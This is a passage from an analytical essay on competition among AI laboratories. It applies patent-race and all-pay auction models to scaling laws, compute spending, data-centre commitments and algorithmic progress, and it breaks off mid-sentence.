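A race with a single prize cannot show how the gap between firms changes over years of competition, so Vickers studies two firms that bid for a sequence of patents, each for a cheaper way to make their product. The higher bidder wins each patent. Between auctions, both firms sell to customers, and their profits depend on the technology each has. Whether the gap grows depends on which firm gains more from the next patent.

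If the firms compete fiercely on price, the one with lower costs wins every patent and its lead keeps growing. Under milder competition, where firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price, the firm that is behind may gain more from the next patent. In that case it wins the patent and takes the lead, and the other firm then has more to gain from the one after that. Vickers finds this alternation likely if each patent brings only a modest improvement.

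For a single patent under this milder competition, he gives an exact condition. Let *M* be the difference between the highest price any customer would pay and the leader's cost per unit. Let *b* be the follower's extra cost per unit, and *s* the saving that the patent offers compared with the leader's present cost. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and both firms stay in the market whoever wins, the follower gains more from the patent when

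2*M* > 5*b* + 8*s*

With *M* = 100 and *s* = 10, the follower outbids the leader and takes the lead if its cost disadvantage is less than 24. If the disadvantage is more than 24, the leader wins and the gap grows. The calculation includes only the profits from one patent, whereas a firm that looked further ahead would also consider how winning affects its position in later auctions. In 1993, Vickers returned to the question of whether gaps grow or shrink, with Budd and Harris.

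For AI, the model suggests that leads would tend to grow if laboratories sold near-identical services and undercut one another's prices, and that leadership would change hands more often if price competition were weaker. But laboratories don't bid for advances at auction, and a follower with a stronger motive to advance than the leader may lack the chips or staff to do so.

### Which conditions hold among AI laboratories

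AI laboratories do not seem to meet enough of the conditions for a small lead to end the race. They have no agreed finishing line. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat AGI as one, but a small lead could end the race only if the laboratories also agreed on what counts as AGI and expected the first to build it to take most of the reward. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finishing line, so a trailing firm still profits from further progress. In both main patterns of behaviour they study, one with racing and one with restraint, the trailing firm goes at full speed.

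Laboratories can see only part of each other's progress. Anyone can test a model that a rival has released, but the rival may be using a better one internally, as in the variant of Fudenberg and Koh's race model with hidden capabilities. In the ten-step race, a follower can contest a lead only if it can make up the distance before the leader notices. If a trailing laboratory could work 50 percent faster than the leader and hide its progress for six months, it would gain the equivalent of three months of the leader's work. It could then contest a two-month lead but not a one-year lead.

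The leader also needs to be able to speed up. Firm A could deter B because it normally took one step a round but could take two if necessary. A laboratory that already uses all the chips and researchers it can get cannot deter rivals this way. It will stay ahead of rivals that are no faster, but it cannot speed up in response to a faster one.

Laboratories differ in their costs and resources. In Harris and Vickers's race, such differences help determine which competitor gives up, and they can outweigh a head start. A latecomer with cheaper computing power or more to gain from winning could therefore be the favourite, even if its current model is weaker.

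Progress is more certain the better laboratories can predict the results of spending more on compute. Whether a trailing laboratory can jump ahead depends on algorithmic advances, which can have the same effect as completing an uncertain stage first. Several trailing laboratories continue to train new models, which would be irrational in the ten-step race with visible moves. Their progress may be hidden, they may hope for an algorithmic advance, or they may expect to profit from second place. Any of these could explain their behavior, so we cannot infer from it alone which condition has failed.

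## What scaling laws predict and what they do not

A race resembles steady progress towards a finish line only if the firms know in advance what their effort will yield. Scaling laws are the main evidence that AI laboratories know this. The best-tested laws predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Forecasts of a model's abilities are less reliable, and forecasts of its usefulness are less reliable still.

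### The formula and its constants

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next one. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Even an ideal model would have some loss, because the preceding text does not fully determine the next token.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with the formula

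loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. One shrinks as the model gets larger and the other as it trains on more text. *A* and *B* are constants here, no longer firms.

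In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 data points from the colours in a published chart, left out five outliers and refitted the formula.

| Fit | *E* | *A* | *B* | *α* | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 410.7 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 2085.43 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 |

The constants differ mainly because the 2022 team's fitting program stopped too early, as members of that team later confirmed. The early stop also made the original error margins far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that margins that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. Their own constants are also uncertain, especially *B*, which has a standard error of 1,293.

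### What more compute buys

Training a model takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a laboratory with compute *C* can choose any *N* and *D* whose product is *C*/6. Raising *N* by 1 percent and lowering *D* by 1 percent shrinks the size term by about *α* percent of itself and enlarges the data term by about *β* percent of itself. At the best choice, these changes cancel:

*α* × *A*/*N*^*α* = *β* × *B*/*D*^*β*

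The two terms therefore keep the same ratio at every budget and fall at the same rate as compute grows. If *N* grows in proportion to *C*^*a* and *D* in proportion to *C*^(1−*a*), equal rates require *αa* = *β*(1 − *a*), so *a* = *β*/(*α* + *β*). The reducible loss then falls in proportion to

*C*^(−*αβ*/(*α*+*β*))

| | 2022 constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent *αβ*/(*α*+*β*) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
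| Fall in reducible loss from twice the compute | 10% | 12% |
| Fall in reducible loss from ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same percentage of the remaining reducible loss, so the gains continue, but each further reduction of the same size takes more compute. The change in total loss is also small. With the corrected constants, the best model for a budget of 6 × 10²³ operations has a loss of about 1.97, and ten times the compute lowers it to 1.92. The geometric average of the probability that the model gives to the right token rises from 13.9 to 14.6 percent. Nobody could tell from these numbers what the larger model can do that the smaller one cannot.

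The formula also assumes that training uses each piece of text only once. If a laboratory ran out of new text at that budget and used all further compute to make the model larger, a hundredfold increase in compute would cut the reducible loss by 41 percent instead of 56 percent.

### Two early tests

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls predictably with model size over many orders of magnitude. They advised a laboratory with ten times the compute to make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow about equally, by 3.2 times each. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning rate schedule, which sets how quickly training moves from large adjustments to small ones. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every model regardless of training length, which made short runs look less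 effective than they could have been.

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and beat it on a large range of tasks. With the corrected constants, a well-balanced model needs only about half of Gopher's compute to match Gopher's predicted loss. The new allocation rule, which contradicted Kaplan's curves, was therefore an algorithmic advance equivalent to roughly doubling compute.

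OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a longer extrapolation, from curves fitted to models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after the main training run began, OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve short programming exercises from a test called HumanEval. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were close for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

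This is strong evidence that a laboratory can forecast loss a long way ahead, but weaker evidence that it can forecast capabilities in general. The evidence on capabilities is weaker because OpenAI chose which forecasts to report and withheld the model's size and compute, so outsiders could not repeat the forecasts.

### From loss to benchmark scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance.

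Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens and gives no partial credit. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent, so steady improvement looks like a sudden leap. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that Schaeffer and his co-authors found mostly smooth curves when they used continuous measures, but accepted that some genuine jumps could exist.

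The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) disputes their claim that the abilities "evaporate" under a different measure, and criticises their strict threshold for counting results as emergent. For a race between laboratories, both sides have a point. The jump in usefulness is real, because a customer who needs the whole answer gets no benefit from seven correct tokens out of ten. But a laboratory that tracks the chance of each correct token may be able to predict the jump.

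Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one, as Schaeffer and colleagues explain in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30 percent gets the question right if every wrong answer has a lower probability, but gets it wrong if one of them has 35 percent. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes as models grow, and cannot work this out from total loss.

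In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. They counted a task as predictable if performance was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, or showed too much noise or no trend.

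Lourie and colleagues also found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data looked better. When they compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, some showed a clean trend in one group's results but not in the other's. In at least one case, this happened because one group's models covered too narrow a range of losses. They caution that their findings apply to current practice and that better measurement may remove some of the irregularity.

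Forecasts of irregular curves can still have small errors. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that conventional S-shaped fits missed the accuracy of models by 3.56 percent on average over 66 tasks. A neural network that learned from earlier scores and token-by-token losses reduced the error to 1.99 percent. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute, without first predicting loss. These results make it reasonable to forecast an average over many benchmarks, but they are less reassuring for a laboratory whose position depends on one ability, because the error on a single task can be much larger than the average.

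Loss predicts scores better when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that, in that case, models with equal loss have similar capabilities even if they differ in size or design. Rival laboratories rarely train on the same data, so one laboratory's scaling curve is a poor guide to what another will achieve.

### From scores to useful work

GPT-4 scored in around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but OpenAI described it as less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios and warned that it still made up facts and reasoned incorrectly. Legal work includes many tasks that an exam doesn't test, such as finding the relevant documents and noticing when a client has left something out.

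The length of a job matters too. Suppose a job has twenty steps, each of which must succeed, and nobody corrects mistakes. A model that completes 95 percent of steps finishes 36 percent of jobs, while one that completes 99 percent finishes 82 percent, so a gain of four points on a test of single steps would more than double the number of finished jobs. If the model lacks access to the files it needs, the same gain might not increase that number at all.

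Investors may not need such detailed forecasts. Bowman, an AI researcher quoted on Willison's blog (2023), argued that precise predictions of coarse measures of capability help research teams raise money for very large training runs. A broad improvement across many tasks may be enough to justify the expense even if nobody knows which product will pay for it. But profits in Fudenberg and Koh's race depend on each firm's capability relative to its rival's, and we can't calculate from a formula for loss how much extra profit a lower loss will bring.

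### Does reinforcement learning follow a curve?

After training a model on text, laboratories improve it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and training makes the behaviour behind successful attempts more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or hours of work by a single AI chip, studying how the results grow with compute. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 mathematics problems that they had kept out of training. Their formula, with some letters changed to avoid confusion with the constants above, is

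pass rate = *R*₀ + (*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀)/(1 + (*C*ₘᵢ𝒹/*C*)^*s*)

where *R*₀ is the starting pass rate and *R*ₘₐₓ the ceiling. *C*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *s* measures how steeply the curve rises. With *s* = 2, close to one of their estimates for their final recipe, the model makes 50 percent of the possible gain at *C*ₘᵢ𝒹, 80 percent at twice that compute and 94 percent at four times.

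The gains therefore run out, whereas the reducible loss from text training keeps falling as compute grows. Near the ceiling, a rival with a quarter of the leader's compute can nearly match its score. The leader can stay well ahead only by changing something else, such as using a larger model or a better method.

Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results well up to 45,000. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can be predictable, but the extrapolations are short compared with the GPT-4 forecasts. Each one also needed data from the run it predicted, so a laboratory could not have used it to decide whether to start that run.

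Small details of the method can matter as much as compute. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the last part of the network raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. According to the fitted curve, no amount of compute would have achieved that with the old arithmetic. Yet removing this change from the final recipe made little difference to the smaller model, because other changes had already made training more stable. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods look better at small budgets and worse at large ones. Their forecasts are for new problems of the same kind as those in training. Scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose, but this does not establish how far the gains extend to other work.

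More recent work casts some doubt on the shape of the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the formula with a simpler one, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both explain more than 99 percent of the variation on average within the fitted range. Forecasts are reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but vary more in coding and planning. The ceiling usually appears only at budgets most researchers cannot afford, so they often cannot tell from their data how soon the gains will run out.

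Scaling laws may help laboratories plan training even where they do not predict the final score. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that, in reinforcement learning outside language modelling, the best model size and training settings follow power laws in compute.

### Compute spent on answers

A laboratory can also use more compute after training, for example by letting a model attempt the same problem several times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5 percent, ten attempts give a 40 percent chance and a hundred give more than 99 percent. The extra attempts help only if a person or program can recognise a correct answer. They also help less across a whole benchmark, because *p* may be close to zero on the hardest questions. *Item Response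 Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the usual curves for repeated attempts have to start from a success rate specific to one model and one benchmark.

For tasks with no single correct answer, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point lead gives a player ten-to-one odds of winning. Suppose one side makes ten independent attempts at a task, its rival makes one, and the best result wins. All eleven attempts are equally likely to be the best, so the first side's odds of winning are ten to one. Repeated sampling therefore gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute, whatever the task. An AI system that gains less than this as it works longer would do better to start over several times and keep the best result.

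The calculation also connects compute to the race models, because each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the attempts, as in the contest with *k* = 1 or the race for a single random discovery. Two laboratories with the same model would then compete in something like a lottery, even though both could predict exactly how their odds improve with compute.

### Outside the fitted range

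A smooth curve may fit every model a laboratory has trained and still predict the next one poorly. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted curves to four published sets of training runs using the usual procedure, then searched for other values of the curve's five constants that fitted the data at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach the same target loss was 14 to 146 times as high on the most pessimistic curves as on the most optimistic.

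These are the extremes, and better fitting would remove some of the spread, because the usual procedure often stops short of the best fit. But in an artificial example, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1 percent of the best fit and still differed by a factor of about 75.

The choice of formula adds to the uncertainty. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to 117 training runs on computer code, with average errors of 0.82 and 1.03 percent. The better-fitting one implies that loss can fall to zero with unlimited resources, while the other implies that it cannot fall below about 0.22. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* points out that simple power laws cannot describe the bends that appear in many tasks, and proposes smoothly joining several of them. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed some curvature in their data, where projections from very small models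 differed from those from larger ones.

Rivals that use the same recipe share this uncertainty. It may lead every laboratory to budget the wrong amount without giving the laboratory that is behind a better chance of winning.

Actual forecasts have been more accurate than the worst cases suggest, at least for loss. Delphi is a series of language models that share a single training recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 of the smaller Delphi runs to predict the loss of seven larger ones, the largest of which used 333 times as much compute as the largest of the 81. A standard fit of Hoffmann's formula missed by 0.149 on average, while the Delphi team's own earlier forecast missed by 0.018. A tenfold increase in compute at Chinchilla's budget lowers the loss by about 0.05 on the corrected constants, although on different text. An error of 0.149 could therefore hide the whole benefit of a much larger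 run, while an error of 0.018 would not.

Narrower forecasts on the same models were less successful. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested a method that first predicts loss on worked solutions to school mathematics problems and then converts it into a score. The conversion worked well with stronger models as a reference, but the loss forecast became inaccurate when extrapolated far enough beyond the fitted models. The successful forecasts for GPT-4 and Delphi were of loss over large bodies of text, with an unchanged training recipe. They may also give too favourable a picture if laboratories publish good forecasts more readily than bad ones.

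### One curve for each recipe

For race models, the most important limit is that a scaling law describes one recipe, meaning a particular network design, training procedure and mix of data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that changing the training procedure or the data can change the curve itself. A scaling law predicts how much a model built with one recipe will improve with more compute, but not when a better recipe will arrive. For example, no curve for text training indicated when laboratories would begin to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

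Such changes can move some scores much more than others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute has stayed mostly stable over time, except in mathematical reasoning, where it has kept rising. A forecast based on compute alone would therefore have stayed accurate for many tasks but underestimated later scores in mathematical reasoning.

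A new method can also give a larger advantage to a laboratory with more compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) studies a recipe in which a model starts small and grows during training. To reach the same loss, the ordinary recipe needs 1.6 times as much compute at 10²⁰ operations and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹, where a test run matched the predicted loss. The ratio is projected to reach 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations, because the new recipe changes the scaling exponent and so its advantage grows with compute.

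Suppose only one laboratory has this method, and its rival has twice as much compute. At the smaller scale, the method gives the laboratory the equivalent of 80 percent of its rival's compute, so it stays behind. At the largest scale, it would have the equivalent of 135 percent and take the lead, if the projection holds across four orders of magnitude beyond the test run.

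## How much of a lead compute can buy

If a laboratory can forecast how much extra compute will improve its next model, it can estimate what staying ahead of a rival would cost. The rival can make the same calculation. Part of the race then becomes a contest over who will spend more, and the winner may have little left after paying for its lead.

### From compute to months

Suppose laboratory A has *k* times as much effective compute as laboratory B, and B's effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year. (In the first section, *k* stood for decisiveness. Here it is a ratio of compute.) After *t* years B has *g*^*t* times what it has now, so it reaches A's present level when *g*^*t* = *k*. Taking logarithms gives

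*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

If A has *k* times B's compute and both grow by a factor of *g* each year, the ratio stays at *k* and B remains *t* = ln *k* / ln *g* years behind. With twice the compute and fivefold yearly growth, A's lead is 0.693/1.609 = 0.43 years, or about 5 months. With fifteenfold growth, it is about 3 months.

| A's compute relative to B's | Lead at fivefold yearly growth | Lead at fifteenfold yearly growth |
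|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3 months | 2 months |
| 2 times | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 times | 10 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 10 months |

When compute grows faster, a fixed ratio gives A a shorter lead because B needs less time to multiply its own compute by *k*. To double its lead in months, A has to square the ratio. A full year's lead takes *g* times as much compute as B has.

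Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use trends that imply a *g* of 14. The compute used to train models grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022, and better methods multiplied its effect by 2.8 a year. If A kept the better methods secret and B found none of its own, B would advance fivefold a year instead of 14-fold, and A's lead would last longer.

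These inputs are old, and spending has probably grown more slowly since. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Spending at that pace grows about 1.7 times a year. If training budgets grew at the same rate, and hardware improved by 1.4 times a year and methods by 2.8 times, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, *g* would be about 6.7 and twice the compute would be worth a little over 4 months. This is a rough check, since much of the money pays for serving customers.

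For the same reason, a company with twice as many chips as its rival may have no lead. If it uses half as large a share of its chips for research, the two companies have equal research compute.

### When the highest spender wins

If performance followed compute exactly and every customer chose the best model, the laboratory that spent the most would certainly win, and the others would lose what they had spent. Economists call this an all-pay auction. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, work out how much competitors spend when they choose simultaneously and each knows what the prize is worth to the others.

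Two equal firms compete for a prize of 100. If B knew that A would spend 60, B would spend 61, and A would have done better to spend nothing. If B knew that A would spend 100, B would stay out, and A would have spent far more than it needed to. So neither firm can settle on a fixed amount, and in equilibrium each is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100. A firm that spends *x* wins with probability *x*/100, so its expected prize is *x*, exactly what it spent.

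Each firm spends 50 on average and expects no profit. Together they spend 100 on average, the full value of the prize, and in half of all races they spend more. Adding more equal rivals doesn't change the average total.

A clear cost advantage changes the outcome. Suppose a unit of compute costs B 1 and A 0.5. B would never buy more than 100 units. A can buy 100 units for 50 and be sure of winning, so its expected profit is 50. B's expected profit is zero, and it spends nothing half the time and wins one race in four.

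Winning is less certain in the model from Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023). A firm's performance is proportional to its compute raised to a power, and its chance of winning is its share of the total performance. Firms also spend on safety, but without that spending the model is the same as the contest in the first section, and the power is the contest's decisiveness.

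Two equal firms in such a contest each spend a quarter of the prize multiplied by the decisiveness. For a prize of 100, together they spend 25 when decisiveness is one half, 50 when it is 1, and the whole 100 when it is 2. Baye and colleagues point out that the contest becomes an all-pay auction when decisiveness grows without limit. The table compares that extreme with a decisiveness of 1.

| Prize of 100 | All-pay auction | Contest with decisiveness 1 |
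|---|---|---|
| Total spending, equal costs | 100 | 50 |
| Each firm's profit, equal costs | 0 | 25 |
| Total spending, A's compute at half price | 50 | 44 |
| A's chance of winning, half price | 75% | 67% |
| Profits of A and B, half price | 50 and 0 | 44 and 11 |

In the contest, B never gives up, because even a small outlay gives it some chance of winning. A's cheaper compute therefore reduces total spending only slightly in the contest, but halves it in the auction. Predictable performance makes AI competition more like the auction, but several laboratories have paying customers at the same time, so second place is worth something. Rivals are therefore less likely to together spend as much as the prize is worth, and the weaker ones are less likely to drop out.

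### Data centres as commitments

Bidders in an all-pay auction choose without seeing each other's bids, but large data centres are harder to hide, and the companies that pay for them publish their spending every quarter. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* includes Oracle and puts the latest quarterly total at $230.4 billion, which is $31.8 billion more than the five companies' operations brought in.

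SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which is based on a *Financial Times* report. If a rival built half as much capacity with the same chips, and both companies used all of it to train models, SpaceX's extra compute would give it the lead of three to five months calculated above.

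These sites take a long time to build, so a laboratory that sees a rival break ground can't quickly finish a site of its own. Fitzgerald reports that Meta will start paying to lease two large projects in 2028 and 2029, and that Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

Some of the spending is also hard to reverse. At the end of the third quarter, Alphabet, Google's parent, had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in leases and other obligations. But about 65 percent of its latest investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. Microsoft puts about 75 percent of its capital spending into short-lived equipment such as chips, up from 50 percent a year earlier, according to the Taiwanese news report *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*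 (聯合新聞網). A company that owns mostly chips can leave the race within a few years by not replacing them, or sooner by renting them out.

Whether a visible commitment deters a rival depends on its size. Suppose A commits an amount *x* first, the prize is 100, and the contest has a decisiveness of 1. B chooses *y* to maximise 100*y*/(*x* + *y*) − *y*, which gives

*y* = 10√*x* − *x*

| A's commitment | 4 | 25 | 64 | 100 |
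|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's best reply | 16 | 25 | 16 | 0 |

Each increase in A's commitment up to 25 units leads B to spend more. Beyond 25, B starts to spend less, but A has to commit the full value of the prize to keep B out. If the firms have equal costs, A's best choice is 25, which it would have spent without moving first, so committing early gains it nothing. If A's compute costs half as much as B's, its best choice is 100 units, which keeps B out. A pays 50, and its profit rises from 44 to 50. A data centre is therefore most likely to deter rivals when its owner also has cheaper chips or power than they do, and most likely to provoke matching without that advantage.

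During 2026, Amazon raised its spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, Google from $175–185 billion to $195–205 billion, and Meta from $115–135 billion to $135–145 billion. These increases look more like companies matching their rivals' spending than being deterred by it. But all three may have seen the same growth in customer demand, and Amazon rents out much of its capacity, some of it to competing AI laboratories. A company that did deter its rivals would also have to do so again often, because doubling compute extends a lead by only a few months.

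### The value of waiting

These data centres may not pay for themselves. PYMNTS Intelligence cites a Bank of America survey from November 2026, in which 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the large data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. When returns are uncertain and a firm can't recover its investment by pulling out later, it has a reason to wait even if the project looks profitable today. Waiting gives up some early profit but avoids a loss if conditions get worse. In the literature on real options, this is called the option value of delay.

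Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, adds a rival. Two firms can each pay a fixed cost once to start searching for the same patent, and each then has a constant hazard rate, as in Loury's model. The value of the patent moves up and down at random. If it has no upward or downward trend, a firm without rivals invests only when the expected value of the project reaches *β*/(*β* − 1) times its cost, where

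*β* = ½ × [1 + √(1 + 8*r*/*σ*²)]

Here *r* is the interest rate and *σ* is the yearly volatility of the patent's value. With *r* at 5 percent and *σ* at 30 percent, *β* is 5/3, so the firm waits until the project is worth 2.5 times its cost. Without volatility it would invest as soon as it could break even.

Waiting is less valuable when a rival is already searching, because the rival may make the discovery first. The follower's formula therefore uses the interest rate plus the rival's hazard rate in place of *r*. If that hazard rate is 0.2 a year, the follower invests when its own project is worth about 1.5 times its cost.

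If neither firm has started, Weeds finds two possible outcomes. In one, each firm fears that the other will go first, so one invests early and the other follows later. With the numbers above, the first firm invests when the patent is worth about 1.4 times the cost of the research, whereas a firm without rivals would wait until it was worth 3.1 times. In the other outcome, both firms wait even longer than a single firm would and then invest together, because each knows that investing sooner would bring the rival in sooner and start a race. This second outcome is possible only if going first is never worth more than waiting to invest together. In the example, going first is worth more at some point, so one firm preempts the other.

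The rapid building of data centres despite investors' doubts fits the first outcome better. But companies that expected returns several times their costs would also build quickly, even without fearing rivals. The firms in Weeds's model invest all at once, whereas a real company can secure land and power now and decide later how many chips to buy, so it can keep part of the option to wait without losing its place in the queue for a site.

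### Whether smaller spenders catch up

Gundlach and colleagues argue that even a very large spending advantage eventually stops mattering much. They compare two developers that both start with a training budget of $1,000. One keeps that budget for ever, and the other multiplies it by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better methods, which together multiply the compute from a fixed budget by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year. The leader's effective compute grows 14-fold. Using the 2022 scaling exponent of 0.155, the difference in loss after *t* years is

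gap = *R* × (3.92^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*))

where *R* is the reducible loss of the first $1,000 model, about 0.85. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must eventually close. It grows to 0.20 after a little over three years and then narrows. After ten years it is 0.09, although by then the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much. The timing depends on the exponent: with the older curves that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, the gap would keep growing for about ten years.

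Gundlach and colleagues conclude that in the long run it may be impossible to keep a large advantage simply by having more capital. Measured in time, however, the lead grows every year. After ten years, the developer with the fixed budget would need about nine more years to match the leader's current model. The gap in loss narrows only because each year of progress lowers loss by less than the year before.

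The data give the argument limited support. Gundlach and colleagues found that models in a fixed, low price range had moved closer to the best models on a test of knowledge and reasoning. This shows what a customer with little money can buy, and that may well be a cheap model from a rich laboratory. When the researchers used model size as a rough measure of training compute, the results were inconclusive, and the gap seemed constant or growing. They also doubt that their model applies when AI systems learn through reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves, because such systems can go beyond the fixed body of human text that the loss formula describes.

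Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson qualified the argument a year later in a paper with Fogelson and Brown. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored from 0 to 100, as long as performance never falls with more compute. On a measure without a limit, the result depends on how fast the score rises with compute. If the score is the logarithm of compute, the leader in the example gains ln 14 = 2.64 points a year and the other developer gains ln 3.92 = 1.37, so the gap keeps growing. If the score is the logarithm of that logarithm, the gap settles at a constant. The gap closes only if the score rises even more slowly, provided that its growth is reasonably regular.

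The same ability can be measured in both ways. Suppose again that every step of a job must succeed, and that the leader's error rate per step is always half its rival's. At error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 percent, the leader's model has an even chance of completing a job of about 690 steps, and the rival's a job of about 350. When the rates fall to 0.01 and 0.02 percent, the difference in accuracy per step shrinks to a tenth of what it was, but the jobs lengthen to about 6,900 and 3,500 steps, a gap ten times as large. A customer who wants to hand over a whole project would pay more for the leader's model, while one who checks the work every few steps would hardly notice which model did it.

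Fogelson and colleagues give chess as another example. A cheap smartphone can now beat any human player, so a better program adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat people. But the stronger program still has the advantage when two programs play each other. They also note that where capabilities converge, the gap widens first, and it closes more slowly if leading companies keep their best methods secret.

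If two laboratories near the frontier increase their compute at the same rate, the ratio of their compute stays fixed. A laboratory with twice the compute of the other keeps its lead of a few months, while the difference in loss between their models shrinks. If customers buy any model that is good enough for the job, the leader will earn less and less from that lead. But a government contract that goes to the best-performing model would still go to the leader, however small the difference.

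## How irregular algorithmic advances are

A lead in compute can disappear when a rival finds better methods. How often that happens depends on whether algorithmic efficiency grows through many small improvements, which tend to average out, or through a few large ones that one developer finds first.

### Measuring what compute does not explain

Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress by taking the improvement in AI systems, subtracting what additional compute should have produced, and crediting the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate technological progress. The remainder usually includes gains from better training data too.

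Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They took Hoffmann's formula for loss and multiplied model size and the amount of training text by factors that grow exponentially over time. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means efficiency grew 2.7 times a year.

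The trend is smooth because the formula assumes a constant rate, so it can't show whether the advances themselves came smoothly. When Ho and colleagues let the rate change once, a change at the start of 2017 made a pronounced difference, but a change in any of the next three years made little.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They assume that

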